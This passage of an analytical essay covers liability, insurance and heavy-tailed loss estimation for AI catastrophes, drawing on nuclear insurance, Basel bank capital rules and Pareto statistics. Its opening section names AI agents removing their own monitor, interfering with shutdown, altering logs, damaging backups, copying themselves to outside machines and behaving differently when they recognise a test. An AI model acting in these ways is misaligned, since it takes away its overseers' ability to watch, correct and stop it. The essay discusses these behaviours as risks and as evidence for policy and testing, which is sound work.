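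| Exercises in which people try to stop an agent | Success changes gradually with capability | Success collapses beyond some level of capability |
| Interference with monitors and shutdown | Usually fails or comes to light quickly | Succeeds more often, even while losses are small |
| Recovery from large failures | Repairs outpace new damage | Agents also damage backups and repair tools |

The evidence so far on whether such failures can be contained is mixed. Hugging Face responded quickly to the attack on its servers, but the Medicare break-in was discovered late, and the OpenAI agent removed its own monitor.

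Searches of old records are especially useful because they reduce the selection problem. The continuity hypothesis becomes more convincing if developers search all their logs and find only clumsy, minor misbehaviour, and less convincing if the searches keep turning up cases more serious than those live monitoring caught. Agents that can alter the logs would weaken this test, so investigators would need copies the agents cannot reach.

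Developers could gather evidence before a disaster by running exercises in which they release increasingly capable agents into an isolated network and measure how often a defending team regains control. A fall in the team's success rate from 95 to 90 percent as the agents improved would suggest a gradual change, while a fall from 95 to 10 percent between two successive models would suggest a threshold. However, agents that recognised the exercise might behave differently in real use.

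Operators of power grids and hospitals could likewise switch off their AI systems for a day and measure how long they take to recover. To test for correlated failure, several operators that rely on the same model would have to do this at once, because an operator that did it alone might recover with help that would be unavailable if all of them failed.

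## Liability and insurance when AI losses exceed a developer's assets

Bankruptcy would limit what an AI developer pays for a catastrophe, but it might do little to reduce the harm. A fraud usually ends when the money runs out, but a harmful AI model can keep running as long as someone supplies the computers. People could still use published weights after the developer closed, and an agent that had copied itself to outside machines might also continue to run.

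Insolvency is more likely to stop a model that runs only on computers the developer rents, because cloud companies eventually cut off customers who don't pay. But a court may let a bankrupt firm keep running a profitable service, and a trustee could sell the model's weights to another company. Bankruptcy could even prolong the harm if the engineers who know how to fix the model leave.

An AI loss that exceeds a developer's assets would leave victims without full compensation, as happens after a fraud. Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that developers also do not bear the cost of harms spread thinly across society, and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards.

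### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether the leading AI developers would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full, if a court held them liable for about $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several. An AI system might cause much more than $20 billion in harm.

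The answers rest on the companies' finances in 2025:

| Developer | Finances | Judgment-proof at $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions | Extremely unlikely |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with a very rich owner and a supercomputer | Less likely than for other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with heavy losses | Uncertain |
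| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, with revenue of about $2 billion a year | Plausible, unless it could raise more money |
| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue of $30 million to $100 million a year | Plausible |

The start-ups' main assets were their algorithms, brands and staff, which are hard to turn into cash for victims. OpenAI's investors might have covered a large judgment, but they might also have rushed to sell their shares.

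Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's filing for a stock market listing. At the end of June, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 percent of Anthropic's cash, so the company is no longer judgment-proof at that level.

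A larger judgment might still bankrupt Anthropic, and victims would then have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Suppose a disaster drove away its customers, victims claimed $200 billion and suppliers claimed another $200 billion for broken contracts. If these claims ranked equally and only $130 billion was available, victims would get $65 billion, about a third of what they were owed.

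OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* values the company at $852 billion, but a valuation depends on expected profits and could collapse after the same disaster that created the liability. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. Without debt, victims would not have to compete with lenders for the company's assets, but the low capital spending suggests that OpenAI owns few data centres that a trustee could sell.

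The share of expected AI losses that a developer could not pay depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose losses start at $1 million, follow a Pareto distribution and cannot exceed $100 trillion. If the tail exponent α is 1.1, a developer with $131 billion could not pay about 16 percent of the expected loss. If α is 2, which means a thinner tail, the unpaid share would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent.

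Trout concludes that the AI industry has bigger problems than being judgment-proof. Competition for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from one another's safety research may each do more to discourage safety work. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This guess rests on intuition, but it is a fair warning that developers might not be careful even if they were able to pay for the harm they cause.

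### What insurers cover and exclude

Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses that insurers lack the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

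Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk that they have not priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that do not mention AI. Brokers generally expect these policies to cover the kinds of AI mishap seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. A few insurers now sell AI-specific policies, but these pay at most $50 million, or 0.25 percent of the $20 billion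 in Trout's test.

Insurance covers catastrophes even less. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to also exclude failures of the underlying AI model, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the business market and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. This exclusion would protect insurers from correlated failures but leave their customers exposed. It would also be hard to apply, because without good logs nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's software caused a loss.

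### The nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a special liability regime for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. It has four parts:

- **Strict liability:** victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- **Exclusive liability:** victims could sue only the developer, and not its suppliers or customers.
- **Limited liability:** the law would cap the total that the developer owes.
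- **Compulsory insurance:** every developer of the most advanced models would have to buy cover.

Trout would hold the developer liable because it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when a model acts with little human direction. Trout would also require insurance, partly because the firms that most underestimate the danger may be the ones that move fastest. A premium would make them pay for the risk in advance, whatever they believed about it.

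The proposal copies the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents in the US. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of harm. Reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, which they pay only after an accident. If an accident caused $10 billion of harm, insurers would pay $500 million and operators would pay the other $9.5 billion, or about $100 million for each of roughly 95 reactors. Operators are not liable for harm beyond these two amounts. Trout and colleagues say the government covers the rest, but the Act only commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary.

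Shared liability gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of coverage, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it sent the warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

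It is uncertain how well this would work for AI. No American nuclear accident has yet required payments from the second layer, so its ability to pay is untested. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would owe a larger share. If five developers split a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion. Foreign developers might stay outside the scheme, even though their models could cause harm in the US.

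### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a plan for insuring AI agents, including their worst risks. Three of its authors, including the lead, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market, but its many co-authors also include people at insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper argues that private insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, and that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Larger losses would need other sources of money.

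One way to cover losses beyond a developer's assets is an industry mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The leading developers would pay into it and cover one another's catastrophic losses. It could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone. A related proposal would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed its victims.

Another source is the catastrophe bond. Investors put up the full amount in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is therefore guaranteed even if the developer is bankrupt. But locking up the full amount is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also know much less about a model's dangers than its developer does, so somebody would have to assess the risk before they could price it.

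The government would cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues argue that it already does so implicitly, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal commitment would let it charge premiums and require safety measures in return. The commitment might also prevent a repeat of what happened after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

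### When sharing losses makes them worse

A mutual normally reduces its members' risk because one member's bad year coincides with ordinary years for the others. Each member pays close to the average loss, which varies less than a single loss does. But pooling can fail to reduce risk when losses have an infinite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that when members share independent losses from the same Pareto distribution, with tail index α at or below 1, each member's chance of paying more than x rises for every x above the minimum loss.

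To see why, suppose n members split all losses equally. A member pays more than x if the total exceeds nx. When x is large, this usually happens because a single loss is bigger than nx. Any of the n losses could be the big one, so the chance is about

n × (m/(nx))^α = n^(1−α) × (m/x)^α.

Sharing losses among n members multiplies each member's chance of losing more than x by n^(1−α). With ten members, the chance falls to a tenth of its original value if α = 2, but more than triples if α = 0.5. A larger pool reduces each member's share of a loss but exposes the member to more losses, and the second effect is stronger when α is below 1.

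Here are the exact figures for two firms, each facing an independent loss of at least $1 million:

| Losses | Payment by one firm | Chance without sharing | Chance with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | More than $10 million | 1% | 0.6% |
| α = 0.5 | More than $100 million | 10% | 14% |
| α = 0.5, each loss capped at $100 million | The full $100 million | 10% | 1% |

No real loss is infinite, but Chen and colleagues show that a similar result holds for capped losses if the cap is high enough. In the second row, the chance with sharing would still be 14 percent if each loss were capped at $200 million. The last row shows that sharing is much more useful when the cap is low, because a firm then pays the full $100 million only if both firms have the largest possible loss. Even with a low cap, sharing raises the chance of paying more than $50 million from 14 to 20 percent, so it protects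 a firm only against the largest payments.

Legal caps on what nuclear operators pay may help to explain how they can share losses at all. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents, which would make uncapped sharing unattractive. They cite the same range for cyber losses. Nobody has measured α for AI misbehaviour, but break-ins by AI agents could plausibly resemble other cyber losses.

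The result concerns the risk to a pool's members, and victims may still benefit from pooling. Suppose five developers have $20 billion each and one of them causes $100 billion of harm. Victims would get at most $20 billion without a pool but could get the full $100 billion with one, although all five developers would be ruined. Developers might therefore refuse to join unless legally required to. Chen and colleagues also find that both sides can gain when firms pass such losses to outsiders who can tolerate more risk, which supports transferring losses to investors or the government.

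The calculation assumes independent losses. If a shared fault caused equal losses at every developer, sharing would change nothing, whatever the value of α.

### Does a liability cap discourage prevention?

One objection to a liability cap is that a developer gains nothing by preventing harm above it. Trout replies that every developer's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would give the developer a reason to prevent more of the harm.

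The reply works only if the cap is high enough. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing $250 million of expected harm a year. The table shows how much the precaution would save two developers, assuming insurers notice it and reduce premiums accordingly.

| Rule | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $130 billion |
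|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $2.5 million | $65 million |
| $20 billion cap, fully insured | $10 million | $10 million |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured | $100 million | $100 million |

A $20 billion cap quadruples the poorer developer's incentive to prevent a disaster but removes most of the richer developer's. When Trout made the proposal in 2024, the leading start-ups were closer to the poorer developer. Anthropic is now closer to the richer one, so a cap modelled on the $13 billion nuclear layer would probably weaken its incentive.

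A $200 billion cap would strengthen both developers' incentives, but it is ten times what Trout later estimated commercial insurers could cover. The industry or the government would have to provide the rest. If the government did so without charging for the risk, developers would save nothing by preventing the losses it covered. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this problem in the US terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy.

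Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That is a conjecture, and doing less would be an improvement if the activity caused more harm than good. Even with a $200 billion cap, neither developer in the example would pay $150 million for the precaution, although it would prevent $250 million of expected harm. A regulator could require the precaution, and Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

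Another approach is to charge developers for near misses, while they can still pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, favours larger punitive damages for this purpose. Suppose an incident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion to the damages, which a rich developer could afford. But the court would have to estimate that chance, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the added damages to $10 million.

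## Estimating expected loss when the largest losses are unobserved

Insurers setting premiums for AI risk and courts adding damages for near misses both need an estimate of expected loss that includes events larger than any on record. The estimate depends on how often incidents happen, the tail index and the cap on losses. Banks estimated their own rare losses this way for about ten years before international regulators abandoned the approach.

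### How the cap and the tail index set the mean

A truncated Pareto distribution has the shape of a Pareto distribution but rules out losses above a cap H. If the minimum loss is m and α is not 1, the mean is

mean = [α/(1 − α)] × m^α × [H^(1−α) − m^(1−α)] / [1 − (m/H)^α].

At α = 1, the mean is m × ln(H/m)/(1 − m/H). With a minimum loss of $1 million, the formulas give these means:

| Tail index | Cap of $10 billion | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion | No cap |
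|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.65 | $45 million | $232 million | $1.2 billion | infinite |
| α = 1 | $9.2 million | $13.8 million | $18.4 million | infinite |
| α = 1.1 | $6.6 million | $8.2 million | $9.3 million | $11 million |
| α = 1.5 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

At α = 0.65, the estimate for restated accounts, raising the cap on losses 100-fold makes the mean loss about five times larger. At α = 1.5, raising the cap from $10 billion to $100 trillion adds only 1 percent. So an analyst who is confident that α is 1.5 can ignore the cap, but one who thinks it is 0.65 has to work out what would limit the largest losses.

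### Why past averages are usually too low

In the distribution with α = 0.65 and a cap of $1 trillion, only about one loss in 420 exceeds $10 billion, but those losses account for 81 percent of the mean.

A researcher with records of 100 incidents has a 79 percent chance of seeing no loss that large. In that case, the recorded losses will average about $45 million, a fifth of the true mean. With 1,000 incidents, there is a 65 percent chance that no loss exceeds $100 billion, and the expected average is then $103 million, less than half the true mean. The average can also be far too high, since a single loss of $500 billion among 100 incidents would push it above $5 billion.

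### Fitting the tail above a threshold

Extreme value theory offers a way to use the large losses that researchers do have. It relies on a theorem named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > w, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ equals 1/α when the tail is heavy. The analyst doesn't have to model the small losses, which may have different causes from the large ones.

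The analyst first chooses a threshold high enough for the approximation to be good but low enough to leave sufficient data. Chen and Wang mention a rule of thumb of using the largest 1 to 5 percent of losses. In their example, the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate of α settles at about 0.85 with a threshold near the top 5 percent. The analyst then finds the values of ξ and σ that make the observed losses most likely, and uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance of larger losses.

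Analysts often check the tail by plotting the average excess over a rising threshold and looking for a straight line. This check fails for the heaviest tails, which have an infinite mean, because the plotted averages have no finite value to approach.

Even a good fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 100 of 2,000 recorded losses exceed $10 million and the estimate of ξ is 1.25, so α is 0.8. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√100, or 0.225, so going two standard errors either way gives a range for α of 0.59 to 1.25. If losses above the threshold follow a simple Pareto curve, the best estimate is that one loss in 5,000 exceeds $10 billion. That estimate becomes one in 1,200 if α is 0.59 and one in 110,000 if α is 1.25.

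### Losses with a known maximum

Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite. But if all the recorded losses are far below that maximum, the data can look as if they came from a distribution with an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to estimate the mean that accounts for both facts. It is the general form of the method they used for bank losses.

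The analyst starts by setting the maximum H from outside knowledge, such as the value of a firm, and then converts each loss y into

z = m − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − m)].

This barely changes losses far below the maximum but stretches those close to it. If H is $1 trillion, a loss of $1 billion stays almost the same, $500 billion becomes about $693 billion, and $990 billion becomes $4.6 trillion. The converted losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to those above a threshold u. Converting the fitted curve back gives the mean of the real losses above u:

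mean = u + (H − u) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), where k = ασ/H.

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software can calculate. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

There are two simpler ways to impose a maximum. Truncation, as in the first table, removes losses above H and makes all the remaining ones proportionally more likely. The other way is to count every loss that would have exceeded H as exactly H, which suits a fraud that stops when the money runs out. At α = 0.65 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the means are:

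| Treatment of the maximum | H = $10 billion | H = $1 trillion | H = $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | $45 million | $232 million | $1.2 billion |
| Shadow mean | $62 million | $319 million | $1.6 billion |
| Larger losses counted as H | $70 million | $358 million | $1.8 billion |

For the same α, Taleb and Cirillo's formula gives a higher mean than truncation does, although they write the opposite. The choice of method changes the mean by a factor of about 1.5, while the choice of maximum changes it by a factor of about 26.

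The method works best when the maximum is easy to defend. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies it to pandemic deaths and uses today's world population as the maximum. AI misbehaviour has no equally obvious maximum. For a single deployment, it might be the value of everything the system can reach plus any spillover losses, and for loss of control, it might be everything people have.

### What happened when banks tried this

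The Basel II rules, which international regulators agreed on in 2004, gave banks a choice of ways to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses such as fraud. The simplest method set the amount at 15 percent of the bank's gross income. The advanced measurement approach let a bank use its own statistical model, and US regulators required the largest banks to use this approach.

*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method. A bank sorted its losses into as many as 56 groups, based on eight business lines and seven types of event. For each group it fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to their size. It then worked out the distribution of its total yearly loss and held enough capital to cover all but the worst year in 1,000.

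Many banks had to estimate that year from only 10 or 15 years of data. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) gives an example from a US bank. Three lognormal curves fitted one group of the bank's losses almost equally well, but they implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. A few new losses could move the bank from one estimate to another.

Few banks had suffered enough large losses to estimate the tail of their loss distribution, so banks added other banks' losses from shared databases. ORX, the largest of these databases, removed details that might identify a bank, which made it hard for other banks to argue that a particular loss was irrelevant to them. Penalties for rigging LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, could raise the capital requirements of banks that had no part in setting it. GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk*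 reports that the German bank Commerzbank once blamed a fall in its capital ratio on damage claims against other banks.

The approach also gave banks little reason to become safer. Expert judgment and evidence of better controls were supposed to inform the models, but US regulators worried that banks would use them to lower their capital. Ames and colleagues report that banks broadly believed such evidence could only raise their capital requirement. A bank might fix the weakness behind a large loss and still have to hold more capital because of the loss. Ames and Schuermann worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and Scott was a consultant to State Street, a bank with an unusually high requirement, so they had some interest in criticising the rules. But regulators reached a similar view of the models.

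In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing banks' own models from the capital rules. The committee had found the models too complex, and banks' practices varied so much that people could not compare the results and had lost confidence in them. In *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, Hinchliffe blames failings by both banks and regulators.

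The proposed replacement for the models was a formula based on a bank's accounts and its average past losses. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the models and standardise them. They simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose underlying risk never changed, and found that the formula could more than double a bank's required capital from one year to the next. The formula is unstable because it relies on averages of heavy-tailed losses, which are themselves unstable.

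*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that many banks planned to keep their models for the separate reviews that supervisors make of each bank. The US has been slower to change its rules. In March 2026, its regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital requirements, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). On 1 December, the Federal Reserve said it expected to finalise its new capital rules shortly (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

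This history is discouraging for precise estimates of AI losses. By 2015 ORX had about 350,000 loss records, while AI misbehaviour has only a handful of well-documented cases and hardly any dollar figures. But regulators were asking for something especially difficult, a single number for each bank that could be used to set its required capital. An estimate used only to choose between precautions can be much rougher.

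Ames and colleagues proposed that regulators use pooled data to set the shape of the tail, leaving each bank to estimate only the scale of its losses. The same approach could also work for AI. If developers had to use a common tail index, they could not pick one that understates their risk. Their estimates would also be easier to compare, though an error in the shared index would affect all of them.

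### Borrowing a tail from fraud

Perrier's lookalike distributions could provide a way to use fraud data in an AI estimate. The model draws rare extreme failures with a small probability ε, and fraud data could supply the tail index for those failures.

Perrier tests the approach on an imaginary delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. In one version, using AI at all three stages cuts the average total cost or delay from 13.0 to 11.8 units, but raises the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 50 to 63. In another version, where the business moves between normal operation and various states of failure, using AI raises both averages. Perrier chose the inputs, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about AI.

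One of those inputs also shows why a borrowed tail distribution needs the right scale. Perrier gives the AI forecaster a 2 percent chance of an "extreme" error, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.74. But the forecaster's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. An analyst who borrows a tail index from fraud likewise still has to find out how much damage a typical serious AI incident does.

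In their review of risk modelling, Touzet, Perrier and colleagues recommend starting with a scenario that traces each step from a hazard to the harm. This could help to set the cap, because the analyst must state what the AI system could reach and what would stop it. They also warn that a popular method for estimating cyber risk often assumes independent causes and light-tailed or bounded inputs, so it can understate extreme losses.

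When there are no data, Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts in a structured way, and fraud data could be used to check the answers. Suppose experts think that one serious AI incident in ten would cost more than $10 million and one in 100 more than $1 billion. These answers imply that α is ln 10/ln 100, or 0.5, a heavier tail than any of the fraud studies found. The experts might have a good reason to expect a heavier tail, but they should be able to explain it.

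Updating the model as AI data arrive can create a false sense of safety. If the first 500 incidents include no extreme failure, the value of ε that best fits the data is zero. Yet an ε of 0.6 percent would produce such a record about 5 percent of the time. Bayesian methods, which Touzet and colleagues favour, avoid this by combining the new data with an earlier estimate of ε, so the estimate falls gradually.

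Fraud may also be a poor model for AI risk, because frauds face limits that AI systems may not. If losses from losing control of an AI system follow a different distribution from losses in ordinary incidents, a tail index estimated from ordinary incidents will not describe them.

### A worked estimate

Suppose AI misbehaviour causes 20 incidents a year with losses of at least $1 million each. This rate is invented because nobody has measured the real one. The table shows the expected annual loss, which is the rate times the mean of a truncated Pareto distribution, for two caps on the loss per incident and two borrowed tail indices. The higher index, 1.2, is at the bottom of the bias-corrected range for bank losses.

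| Incidents a year | Tail index | Expected yearly loss, cap of $10 billion | Expected yearly loss, cap of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | $900 million | $4.6 billion |
| 40 | 0.65 | $1.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 20 | 1.2 | $101 million | $112 million |
| 40 | 1.2 | $202 million | $225 million |

The expected loss depends most on the tail index, α. Lowering α from 1.2 to 0.65 multiplies the expected loss by 9 with the lower cap and by 41 with the higher one. Raising the cap multiplies the expected loss by 5 if α is 0.65 but adds only 11 percent if α is 1.2. The expected loss is proportional to the number of incidents, so an estimate of the incident rate would have to be wrong by a factor of 41 to match the largest effect of the tail index.

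Losses in most years would be far below the average. With 20 incidents a year, an α of 0.65 and a cap of $1 trillion, there is an 80 percent chance that no incident in a given year reaches $1 billion. In such years, total losses would average about $380 million, compared with $4.6 billion across all years.

The tail index also affects which precaution is better. Suppose a regulator can either halve the number of incidents or cut the cap from $1 trillion to $10 billion, for example by restricting what AI systems can reach. If α is 0.65, halving incidents saves $2.3 billion a year and cutting the cap saves $3.7 billion. If α is 1.2, halving incidents saves $56 million a year and cutting the cap saves $11 million.

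### Is extrapolation just guesswork?

A critic could say that these figures only reflect the assumptions behind them. Nobody has observed a $1 trillion loss from AI misbehaviour, and the banks' experience shows how widely estimates from different models can differ even with much better data.

The criticism is right about precision. An analyst can test a fitted tail by fitting it without the latest data and checking whether it predicts how often large losses occur in that data. But this test works only for loss sizes that occur fairly often. For larger losses, the analyst has to assume that the fitted curve still holds.

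Any decision about precautions depends on some view of the largest losses, so a developer who refuses to extrapolate is still making an assumption about them. Budgeting for the past average, for example, assumes that nothing much worse will happen. That assumption is harder to notice than a Pareto tail but no better supported.

There is also some evidence that loss records are informative. Curti and Migueis found that US banks' past operational losses helped predict their future ones, for every type of event and after accounting for many other differences between banks. They think past losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls. This supports using incident records to identify the riskier AI developers, but it is weaker support for using them to estimate a loss far larger than any on record.

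Publishing a range is probably more sensible than publishing a single figure. The worked estimate runs from about $100 million to $9.3 billion a year, which is too wide to set a premium, but it shows that better evidence about the tail would be more useful than a more exact count of incidents.

### A tiny chance of unlimited loss

The opposite worry is that catastrophic losses would dominate every decision, however unlikely. The St Petersburg paradox, an old gambling puzzle, has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

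A cap on the prize removes the paradox. If the casino can pay at most 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth $41, and doubling the casino's money adds only $1. The size of the cap has only a modest effect because the prizes have a tail index of 1, as it does in the second row of the first table.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a version of the problem that a cap on money does not solve. He asked how much people should give up today to have a little more in an uncertain future. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In a standard model, if future consumption is a fraction e^(−Y) of today's, an extra unit of it is worth e^(ηY), where the positive number η measures how quickly that value rises as people get poorer.

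If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average of e^(ηY) is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from limited data, their uncertainty about it gives Y a power-law tail. The average is then infinite, because e^(ηY) grows faster than the probability shrinks as Y increases. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" implies that people should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

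William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires both a heavy tail and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus argued that the second assumption is implausible because it implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, and people do not behave that way, individually or collectively.

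Weitzman accepted that a finite answer requires some bound, but stressed that the answer depends heavily on the bound chosen. If η = 2 and consumption cannot fall below 1 percent of today's level, an extra unit of consumption is worth at most 10,000 times its value today. If the floor is 0.01 percent, it is worth up to 100 million times its value today. So the disagreement is largely about how bad the worst outcome would be, which loss data cannot settle.

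When losses are finite, very small probabilities of extreme losses need not dominate the expected loss. Suppose that α is 0.65 and the cap on losses is $10 billion, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the true cap is $100 trillion. This chance raises the mean loss per incident by only about $1,100, from a base of $45 million. A 4 percent chance of the higher cap would double the mean, and a probability that large deserves attention.

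Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than a $100 trillion loss will estimate a larger expected loss. But if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, every option that leaves some chance of it has the same infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to choose between precautions. People can still compare precautions by how much they reduce that chance and how much they cost.
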